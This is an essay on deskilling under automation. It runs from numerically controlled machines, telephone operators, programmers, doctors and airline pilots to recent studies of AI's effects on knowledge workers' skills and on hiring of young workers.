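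Braverman discussed numerical control ten years before Noble's book and saw no technical obstacle to a machinist learning to write the programs. He thought this almost never happened because it was cheaper to split the work among a programmer, a tape-preparation clerk and a machine operator. Noble found that managers could not easily do without skilled operators. Tapes contained mistakes, tools wore down, castings varied, and an operator who followed instructions exactly could produce scrap. From the late 1960s General Electric let operators at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, run a group of numerically controlled machines with much less supervision, but it ended the experiment in the 1970s. Noble thought the managers had come to fear for their authority.

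Other researchers found more variety in who programmed the machines. Bryn Jones, who studied British engineering plants around 1980, found that the operators' part in programming depended on each plant's products, its unions and the firm's habits. Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and their colleagues compared British and West German factories and found that the German ones more often let skilled workers program on the shop floor. Shop-floor programming was easier by then because the newer machines had their own computers. In the United States, Maryellen Kelley surveyed about a thousand plants in the late 1980s and found machinists writing programs in many of them, particularly the smaller ones.

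These studies support Braverman's view that the machine did not determine who would do the programming, but they contradict his claim that employers would almost never give that work to the machinist. The size of the firm seems to have mattered a good deal. A large plant that made long runs of the same part could keep a programming office busy, while a small shop with constantly changing orders saved time by letting the machinist write the program. This is close to what Babbage would have predicted, since a firm gains from separating out the skilled part of a job only if it has enough of that work to keep someone busy all day.

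### Wages and jobs since the 1950s

Case studies cannot show how common each outcome was. *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) used wage reports from 169 countries between 1953 and 2008, and job counts from censuses and surveys in 146 countries. It divided manufacturing workers into three groups. Craftsmen, such as loom fixers and cabinetmakers, needed to understand the materials and all the stages of production. Other production workers ran machines or did simple manual jobs. White-collar workers ranged from clerks to managers.

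In 86 countries with data for the whole period, craftsmen earned about 37 per cent more than other production workers in the 1950s and about 9 per cent more in the 2000s. (Kunst gives the gaps as 31.8 and 8.3 log points.) In 1953, loom fixers, who set up and repaired textile looms, earned 27 per cent more than the weavers who ran them, but by 2008 they earned only 2 per cent more. Machine compositors, who set type, went from earning 19 per cent more than printing pressmen to earning 3 per cent less. One reason was a machine that punched typesetting instructions onto paper tape, which another shop could use to set type without its own compositors. The compositor's job kept its title but came to require much less training.

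Craftsmen's share of manufacturing jobs also fell, by about 4 percentage points a decade, while the shares of other production workers and white-collar workers each rose by about 2 points. An oversupply of craftsmen would have lowered their pay but raised their share of jobs. Because both fell, Kunst concludes that demand for craftsmen had dropped, and links the drop to factories' growing use of machinery. The United States saw a similar pattern between 1850 and 1910, when the middle of the manufacturing workforce shrank.

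Kunst thinks two views of the century that seemed incompatible can be reconciled. Demand for educated white-collar workers did grow, but Braverman was also right that craftsmen's skills lost much of their value, and other production workers did not gain comparable skills. Economists who compared only blue-collar and white-collar workers had missed this, partly because craftsmen learned their distinctive skills at work, so the difference between the two blue-collar groups does not show up in schooling. In Kunst's surveys, 27 per cent of craftsmen and 26 per cent of other production workers had finished secondary school.

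The evidence for Braverman is weakest in the rich countries he wrote about. Craftsmen's relative pay fell there too, but only about half as fast as in poorer countries. The shares of craftsmen and of other production workers each fell by about 2.6 percentage points a decade, though neither decline is statistically significant, while the white-collar share rose by 5.2 points. Factory employment in rich countries therefore shifted mainly towards office work, not unskilled work. Kunst's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* (2019), a shorter account of the same research, suggests that these countries were the first to adopt digitally controlled machines, which replaced operators as well as craftsmen.

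Pay is also an imperfect measure of skill, for the same reason that it was in Babbage's pin factory. Weaker unions or a higher minimum wage could narrow the pay gap between a loom fixer and a weaver without changing either job. The white-collar group combines filing clerks with engineers and directors, so its growth does not show whether clerks' work was becoming simpler. According to MR Online, Braverman thought much white-collar work was changing in exactly the same way as manual work, but factory statistics cannot show whether he was right.

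## Operators, programmers and doctors, 1920–2022

Telephone operators are a better test of Braverman's claim about office work than factory wages are. Their work was partly manual, but employers hired them for their schooling, memory and manners. Machines took over most of the work between the wars.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around nine in ten operators were white women born in the United States, and most of these women were 25 or younger. Employers wanted high-school graduates who could do quick sums, write legibly and stay calm with irritable customers. Former operators remembered the job as better paid and more sociable than factory work, but the pace was punishing and up to 40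 per cent left each year.

Mechanical switching let customers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. Inventors had a working system in the 1890s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s. By 1930 about a third of its telephones had dials, and the last exchange switched in 1978. In a medium-sized town, everyone usually switched on the same day, after two or three years of preparation. Similar towns switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

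Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure what happened to the women. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and old newspapers, then compared 261 smaller cities that had dial service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Historians who follow people from one census to the next usually have to leave women out, because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators to the next census, along with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

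When a city changed to dial, the number of young women working there as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent. Women already in the job were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, which is about a third below the rate in cities that kept their switchboards. Those over 25, who were the likeliest to have made a career of it, were also about 7 points less likely to have any job at all. Among the operators who still worked, the change made it about 10 points more likely that they had moved to a lower-paying occupation. Operators in cities without dial service later held jobs that paid about 8 per cent more than those of their matched neighbours, and automation removed more than half of that advantage. (Feigenbaum and Gross describe this as a fall of 5 per cent against a rise of 8, but their regression compares the women with their neighbours, not with their own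 earlier pay.)

Girls who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other jobs grew by about as much as telephone operating had shrunk. Typing and secretarial work replaced about a third of the lost share, and waitressing more than half. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the supply of educated young women.

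Waitresses earned less than operators, and the typical pay of the occupations that young women held fell by about 1 per cent, or 2 per cent for those aged 20 and under. The estimate for the employment rate has a wide margin of error, which only just excludes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. In manufacturing cities and during the Depression, the new jobs seem not to have kept up with the losses.

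In English bootmaking, by contrast, established workers kept their jobs and the young had to look elsewhere. The speed of the change probably explains the difference, since bootmakers lost their customers over decades, while a switchboard lost its local calls in a few minutes.

Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which took more training and experience. Young white American-born women made up 68 per cent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 but only 28 per cent in 1940. The average operator was therefore probably more skilled after automation, but the women who had lost their jobs did not benefit. Operators had little power to negotiate because company unions had replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s.

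### Planners and coders

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the American sociologist Philip Kraft argued that employers were now deskilling computer programming too. He had interviewed programmers and their managers, and according to a column in *Communications of the ACM*, he admitted that he had become "a partisan on the side of the programmer".

Early programmers often worked out the problem and designed, wrote and tested the program themselves. Their managers complained that programs came late, cost too much and made sense only to the people who had written them. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the period, describes a conflict between the programmers' craft practices and management techniques presented as scientific. Kraft thought managers had found a solution in three new practices: structured programming, which builds every program from a few standard patterns;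 modules, which are separate pieces with defined connections; and "canned" programs, which a firm could buy ready-made. A few analysts could then plan a program and give each module to a coder who knew nothing about the rest.

Kraft described the aim as "making more of a product with fewer skilled, and therefore fewer expensive, workers", which is the Babbage principle applied to software. The quotation comes from *A book review* by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had campaigned for structured programming as a way to write correct programs. Kraft also wrote that nothing in the logic of programming or computing had made the change necessary, to which Dijkstra added "(sic!)".

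Kraft was right that the split existed. American labour statistics still distinguish computer programmers, who mostly write code to somebody else's design, from software developers, who do the designing. But developers came to far outnumber programmers, whereas Kraft expected a small number of developers to direct a mass of low-paid programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 500,000 programmers in 2000 and fewer than 150,000 in 2022, when there were about 1.5 million developers. Part of the fall is a change of job title, and some coding went to lower-paid workers in India. But the median programmer still earned $97,800 in 2022 and the median developer $127,260, compared with $46,310 for all American workers.

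One reason is that a design detailed enough for an ignorant coder to follow is already most of a program. Where the translation really was mechanical, it was cheaper to use a compiler, software that turns a programmer's instructions into machine code. Compilers had taken over the work of hand coders in the late 1950s, and the remaining programmers wrote larger programs. The other reason is demand. Ensmenger (2010) cites a 1960s magazine article, Lois Mandel's "The Computer Girls", which claimed that the country had 20,000 women programmers and needed 20,000 more, and that a talented one could earn $20,000 a year, more than twice a typical family's income. Mandel was promoting the career to her readers, but employers did keep hiring for decades. Unlike cheaper cloth, which had not sold fast enough to save the weavers, cheaper software sold fast enough that employers needed far more programmers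 than before, even though programmers had no licence and hardly any unions to protect them.

### Were doctors losing control?

In the 1960s many American sociologists believed that almost every occupation would become a profession. Marie Haug disliked these "syrupy ideas" so much that in 1973 she proposed the reverse, which she called deprofessionalisation, using doctors as her case. In *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* (1988), she looked at three things doctors might be losing.

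Doctors were losing their monopoly of knowledge. Patients had more schooling than before and could buy medical handbooks, but Haug thought that computers were the greatest threat. Programmers could put anything that doctors were able to codify into a machine, even the lessons of experience, and the important skill would then be knowing how to retrieve it. Doctors were also losing authority, as patients increasingly questioned them and wanted a say in decisions, and they were losing autonomy. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, had begun to tie hospital payments to the diagnosis, outside bodies reviewed doctors' decisions to admit and discharge patients, and a business publisher was advertising a book called *Managing Doctors*. Haug concluded that the evidence tended to support her view but was not yet strong enough to confirm it, and suggested checking again in about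 2009.

John McKinlay took a more Marxist view, which he called proletarianisation. His *Introduction* (1988) listed seven things that give an occupation power: control over who enters, what they learn, how they work, whom they serve, their tools, their buildings and their pay. He argued that American doctors had less control over all seven than in about 1900, when a typical doctor owned his instruments and collected fees from his own patients. By the 1980s a corporation often owned the equipment, and the patients were its customers. English weavers had gone through something similar when merchants began to supply their yarn.

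McKinlay thought that about half of doctors were already salaried employees, but that was probably premature. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Survey*, which uses American Medical Association (AMA) figures, employees made up 41.8 per cent of doctors in 2012 and 57.5 per cent in 2024. The two counts may not cover the same doctors, but the share clearly rose. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice* reports that the share of doctors in practices wholly owned by doctors fell from 60 per cent in 2012 to 42.2 per cent in 2024.

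Doctors' incomes held up better than their independence. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, objected that their average earnings had risen from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, a rise even after inflation. Consumer prices had reached about 2.8 times their 1970 level by 1986, so the real gain was only around 1 per cent, though it is still hard to call people on that income proletarians.

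Eliot Freidson, the sociologist whose work Haug and McKinlay were attacking, accepted most of their facts but rejected their conclusions. He replied that medical research produced new knowledge as fast as the public absorbed the old, so the knowledge gap between doctors and the public remained. Doctors also decided what went into the computers and were the only people equipped to interpret what came out, which made "potentially universal access to stored data" meaningless. He agreed that ordinary doctors were losing autonomy, but to other doctors. In his view, the profession was dividing into an elite that set the standards and ran the organisations and a rank and file that followed its rules, but medicine as a whole still governed itself.

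Hafferty (1988), in *Theories at the Crossroads*, pointed out that this made Freidson almost impossible to refute, because his critics were describing individual doctors and he was describing the profession. Hafferty looked for evidence that would count against Freidson, whose own theory implied that the profession was in trouble if ordinary doctors stopped seeing the doctors who managed them as colleagues. Wolinsky suggested the stricter test of whether the managers had permanently stopped treating patients. *Restratification, hybridity and professional elites*, a later review, finds Freidson's description of a medical elite broadly accurate but his explanation still in dispute.

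Freidson predicted what would happen to medicine better than McKinlay did. In 2022, despite computers, nobody could prescribe drugs or operate without a licence, and medical specialists still held most of the top places in American pay tables. But McKinlay's description is more useful for understanding what a worker loses. A machinist still worked under a foreman even if that foreman had once been a first-class machinist, and a salaried doctor whose schedule another doctor sets has less autonomy than one who owns the practice.

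### Jurisdiction

Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, thought that studying one profession at a time missed most of what was happening. In *The System of Professions* (1988) he argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to diagnose and treat a particular kind of problem. *The system of professions*, a review of the book, describes them as "locked in competition for jurisdiction over solvable problems". When one occupation gains jurisdiction, another usually loses it. Unhappy people, for example, once took their troubles mainly to the clergy, then to psychiatrists, and later to psychologists and social workers as well.

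Professional associations do much of the fighting between professions, and their leaders try to improve the position of their members, as *The professions as an object of study* (2008) explains. For example, in 1987 a federal court ruled that the American Medical Association (AMA) and its members had conspired to "contain and eliminate chiropractic as a profession". By then the campaign had failed, and chiropractors had multiplied.

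Abbott split professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Inference is the reasoning a professional needs when the diagnosis does not make the right treatment obvious. Work that needs little inference is easy for outsiders to copy, so professions often hand it to subordinates and keep the work that needs judgment. Doctors passed injections and blood-pressure readings to nurses, and lawyers passed document searches to paralegals. Doctors and lawyers still made the final decisions and usually signed the documents.

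This also divides labour as Babbage described, but the skilled workers do the dividing. A master who split the work of making a coat among several people kept the saving or passed it to his customers. A doctor who owned a practice and hired a nurse also kept the saving. Once a hospital employs them both, it can change which tasks each of them does, and the doctor can rely only on the legal limits on a nurse's work.

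### What the professions had that tailors lacked

Doctors and lawyers had four defences that London's tailors lacked or had only in weak form. All four help members of the profession, but some help clients less.

1. Licensing makes it illegal for anyone else to do the work. Navarro (1988), in *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization*, called the state the main guarantor of doctors' monopoly for this reason. The tailors' nearest equivalent was the old apprenticeship law. Members clearly benefit, since the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2010 that American workers with a licence earned about 15 per cent more than similar workers without one. Patients gain some protection from quacks, but they also pay for scarcity. After Abraham Flexner's 1910 report on bad medical schools, many schools closed, including five of the seven that trained black doctors.
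2. Liability means that a client can sue for a bad decision. It mainly protects clients, and McKinlay counted the cost of malpractice insurance among doctors' chief complaints. It does help members in one way, because an employer who wants to pass a decision to somebody cheaper has to find a person who can lawfully answer for it.
3. Trust comes from meeting the client. A man who bought a coat seldom knew who had sewn it, while a patient knows the doctor. In Freidson's account, the public grants a profession its freedom because people believe that it serves them, whether or not it does. Trust therefore protects members first. It protects clients only if colleagues discipline bad practitioners, and Freidson thought that doctors had deceived themselves about how well they did so.
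4. Control of training lets a profession limit its numbers and set the standard. The flints had tried to do both, but contractors simply hired the people they turned away. Clients get competent practitioners out of it, and members get less competition.

These defences stopped employers from replacing doctors with cheaper unlicensed workers, but they did not stop doctors from becoming employees. Programmers did well without any of them. The defences also do not preserve a person's skill once a machine does the work, as airline pilots discovered.

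### Pilots

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew could not make sense of their instruments and stalled the aircraft, which was otherwise working. All 228 people on board died. The accident increased a long-standing concern that pilots who spend their careers supervising automation forget how to fly without it.

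*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 volunteer Boeing 747 pilots from American airlines, held at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. The researchers had them fly with the automation on, partly off and almost entirely off, and told the co-pilot not to offer advice. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots whether their minds were on the flight.

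The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. Most had hardly practised flying without any automatic guidance, yet they generally stayed on course and made few serious errors, although they had some trouble holding the right speed.

Keeping track of the flight in their heads was much harder. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the computer, only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and made every speed reading false, much as on the Air France flight. All the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall, and eight set off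 that warning four or more times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing, but lose them otherwise. That is plausible, but a sample of 16 pilots is weak evidence, and people who daydream may have been worse at navigating all along. No one had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill they had lost. The best support comes from an older study, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of the rest.

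This is a case of skill loss alone, because nobody had cut the pilots' pay, given their work to somebody cheaper or taken away their licences. The order in which the skills faded also does not fit the expectation that automation leaves people with the thinking, since the skill that decayed was following the progress of the flight, which the computer was supposed to free pilots to concentrate on.

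Aviation already had rules to keep skills from fading. American pilots who have not kept up their practice over the past six months may not fly on instruments alone, whereas most medical licences require only hours of continuing education. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, perhaps on cheap computer simulators. They also wanted pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubted that people can keep their attention on a system that seldom fails. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine reported the findings to the industry in Werfelman (2015), *Use It or Lose It*.

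Regulators had begun to act before the experiment appeared. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and later that year it ordered them to train crews by 2019 to handle stalls and false speed readings. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA still had no adequate way to tell whether pilots could monitor the automation or fly without it. The FAA published fuller guidance in 2022, again recommending regular hand flying, but left airlines to decide how much.

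## What AI has done to the skills and jobs of knowledge workers, 2023–2026

Airline pilots lost some of their skill to automation without losing pay or work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have looked for similar losses among programmers, doctors and writers, and for changes that pilots did not face, such as fewer openings for beginners and jobs that need less judgment. The clearest change so far is in hiring. In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in those occupations have kept their jobs. Studies of whether jobs need less skill, or whether people have lost skill, are much smaller, and their results conflict. Several of them also tested AI systems that are now well out of date.

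### From making to checking

Freelancers notice changes in the content of work early, because clients buy from them one task at a time. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports that clients now often get routine writing or code from an AI system, then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Rajpal's interviews are still under way and the paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this is.

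Translators had the same experience earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies began sending them machine drafts to correct, known as post-editing, at a lower rate than translating from scratch. Correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than writing a new one, so some translators were doing harder work for less money. Rajpal also cites research in which people paid less for work done with AI even when its quality was the same. Low pay for checking is therefore poor evidence that the work is easy, just as it was for Babbage's pin-headers.

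Rajpal calls the change deskilling because writers get out of practice when they correct a machine's errors instead of writing, and because clients think almost anyone can make those corrections. The loss of practice is plausible, but nobody has tested whether freelancers write worse than before. The clients' attitude has lowered the price of the work, though the work may need as much skill as ever.

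In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when checking work requires more knowledge than producing it. In their model, a firm's junior workers solve ordinary problems and pass the difficult ones to experts, whose time is expensive. The AI system makes mistakes that look just like its correct answers, so only somebody who knows the subject can catch them. How the firm uses the system determines what it wants from its juniors.

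- If the AI does the juniors' tasks and the juniors check the results, the firm hires fewer of them and wants them to know more. A checker who knows too little either misses mistakes or keeps interrupting the experts.
- If the AI helps juniors who still do the tasks themselves, the firm can hire people who know less.
- If the AI helps the experts, or answers some of the questions that juniors would have asked them, advice becomes cheaper and the firm can again hire people who know less.

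The same software could therefore raise or lower the skill a job needs. In the first case, the remaining junior jobs require more skill, but fewer people get one. This result is theoretical and depends on the AI making enough mistakes to justify having a knowledgeable person check its work.

An experienced checker's value depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system drafts 100 contracts a week and 10 contain a serious fault. A new graduate catches half of the faults and an experienced lawyer catches nine in ten, so the graduate misses five and the lawyer one. If each missed fault costs the firm £500, the lawyer is worth £2,000 a week more than the graduate as a checker. If a better system makes only one faulty draft in 100, the lawyer's advantage shrinks to £200 a week, and the firm may prefer to use the graduate, or no checker at all. Xu and colleagues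 do not assume that errors become rarer as systems become more capable, but Rajpal expects the gap that checkers fill to close, and thinks that people who have spent years correcting drafts will then have neither their old craft nor a new one.

Some medical studies have measured how well doctors check AI's work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors using AI for diagnosis. Doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a course in AI literacy did not stop other doctors from following bad advice. In a randomised trial, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 per cent with the help of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained very little from a tool that was better than they were at the task. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, which makes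 a doctor's corrections less likely to improve their answers on written cases, though diagnosing a real patient differs from diagnosing a written case.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated which tasks AI might take out of each job. Its Economic Index sorts people's conversations with Claude by occupational task. Its January 2026 report estimated that the tasks people brought to Claude needed 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for tasks in the economy as a whole. Removing those tasks would leave many jobs with simpler work. A travel agent, for instance, would no longer plan complicated trips but would still sell tickets and take payments. A property manager would lose the bookkeeping but keep the negotiating, so the job would become more skilled. The calculation leaves out any new work that people take on in place of the lost tasks, such as checking.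 It also counts a task as removed if people use Claude for it, even though they may only be getting help.

### Skill without the machine

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

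That is a fall of a fifth in three months, which is surprisingly fast for people with so much practice. Comparing two periods cannot rule out other changes, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a signal worth testing, not as proof.

A Norwegian team has since tested it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers recorded the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

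| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse without it at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after using the software than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish result amounts to odds about 27 per cent lower, just outside that range.

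The two studies may both be right. The experienced Norwegians did no better with the software than without it, so they probably did not rely on it enough to lose much skill. The measures also differ, and the Norwegian one leaves out most adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, which doctors might most easily stop looking for. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software raised detection of these small adenomas from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent of patients. The result for the less experienced group also depends largely on four people, because the other three did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. On balance, the Norwegian study makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but one study in each direction does not settle the matter.

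People who are still learning face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in early 2026 with 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. The half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this and similar experiments, notes that the engineers who asked the assistant questions kept most of what they learned, while those who delegated the work to it learned less. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may just have been keener to learn.

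Other experiments suggest that the effect on skills depends heavily on how people use the assistant. The same review describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Those who had access to an assistant while learning scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another group of trials, with 1,222 participants, help from AI improved immediate performance but worsened later unaided work. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

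All these experiments were short, and the learners used assistants that answered questions. A programmer in late 2026 can instead give an entire task to an AI agent, which carries it out alone, and read the result. Shen and Tamkin may well have understated the effect on a beginner who delegates work this way. But such a beginner may also have less need to know the library that the engineers in their experiment were trying to learn.

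The strongest evidence that AI can teach comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. According to *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 per cent more. The most skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their replies fell slightly. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

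The novices learned partly from their colleagues, because the assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations and tuned it towards those of the best agents. Taylor wanted to collect workers' knowledge in much the same way, but here the company gave it to the least skilled workers as advice they could ignore. The best agents got no extra pay for supplying it. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI model. Companies can now let an AI system talk to customers directly, in which case novices don't learn anything.

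AI does not always help novices. SIEPR also describes an experiment in Kenya that gave small-business owners an AI adviser. The less successful owners who used it had lower revenues and profits than similar owners without it, apparently because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. Unlike the support agents, the owners were not dealing with questions that their peers had already answered well.

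### What workers report about control

Evidence about autonomy comes mostly from what workers tell interviewers. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had adopted an AI system for planning radiation treatment. The staff included doctors, medical physicists and the specialists who draw up the plans. Planning took 15 per cent less time and the staff said they felt more confident, so the system was a success by the hospital's usual measures. But within months some were worried. One experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting", and others admitted to accepting plans without knowing why the system had suggested them.

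These people still had their jobs, and a doctor remained responsible for the treatment. They described losing control over their own judgment, partly because they were saving time. They felt rusty, but nobody tested whether they could still draw up a good plan without the system, so they may have lost more or less skill than they thought. The researchers responded by adding a record of who had made each earlier decision, when and why, so that clinicians could weigh a colleague's reasoning against the system's suggestion. Managers could not see the record. It helped with some of the staff's immediate worries, but the researchers were judging their own idea.

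Measured working conditions have changed much less than these interviews might suggest. A large Danish study that SIEPR cites found that AI had changed how workers divided their time between tasks but had not yet affected their hours or earnings. These results do not show who now sets the pace or standard of the work. A programmer who reviews an agent's code for the same salary and hours may have more control over the job than before, or much less.

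### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the largest study of who gets the jobs. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divides them into five groups.

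Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two occupational groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations also rose by about 10 per cent. By June 2026, employment of the younger workers in the two exposed groups was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15 per cent lower in the July 2025 data.

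Firms hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but did not get rid of them faster. Young people in these occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Hiring matters a great deal at this age, because almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left the age group by June 2026. An occupation that stops recruiting will soon have hardly any young people, even if nobody loses a job. English bootmaking shrank in the same way, as established men stayed and boys went elsewhere.

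Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not fall consistently in the second, where workers over 40 tended to gain. This fits Xu and colleagues' model, in which a firm that automates its juniors' tasks hires fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge from practice.

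They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own calculations give good reason for caution. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with a 95 per cent margin of error for the younger group. Each row after the first takes account of another possible explanation of the gap.

| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Margin of error | Ages 35–40 |
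|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 | −1.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 | +1.4 |

Allowing for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the employment gap for young workers, but allowing for education halves it and leaves it statistically uncertain. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's real effect, or graduates may be doing badly for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in exposed jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the first explanation. They also report that the gap is larger in the ADP firms than in national surveys. Their short summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI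 Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

Critics have focused on timing. Two studies, including *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 and before ChatGPT existed. SIEPR accepts the point for 2022, when AI models could do very little of anyone's job. But it notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for such influences, the decline became noticeable in 2024, by which time AI was better and many more firms had adopted it. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains a good part of the decline since 2024 but very little of the decline in 2022.

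In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, because they thought 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump that summer. It also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

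This conflicts with the payroll figures less than it seems to, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Among 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, so their total employment fell by only 2 per cent. Young women likewise found other, slightly worse-paid work when American cities automated their telephone exchanges. Unemployment is therefore a weak test of whether beginners are losing access to skilled work.

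Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) identified American firms that were adopting generative AI, mainly from their job advertisements. According to Xu and colleagues, junior employment at these firms fell by roughly 9 to 10 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters, because they hired less, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from the rest in other ways. SIEPR cites another study in which firms that bought AI services increased their total employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, perhaps because growing firms buy more of everything.

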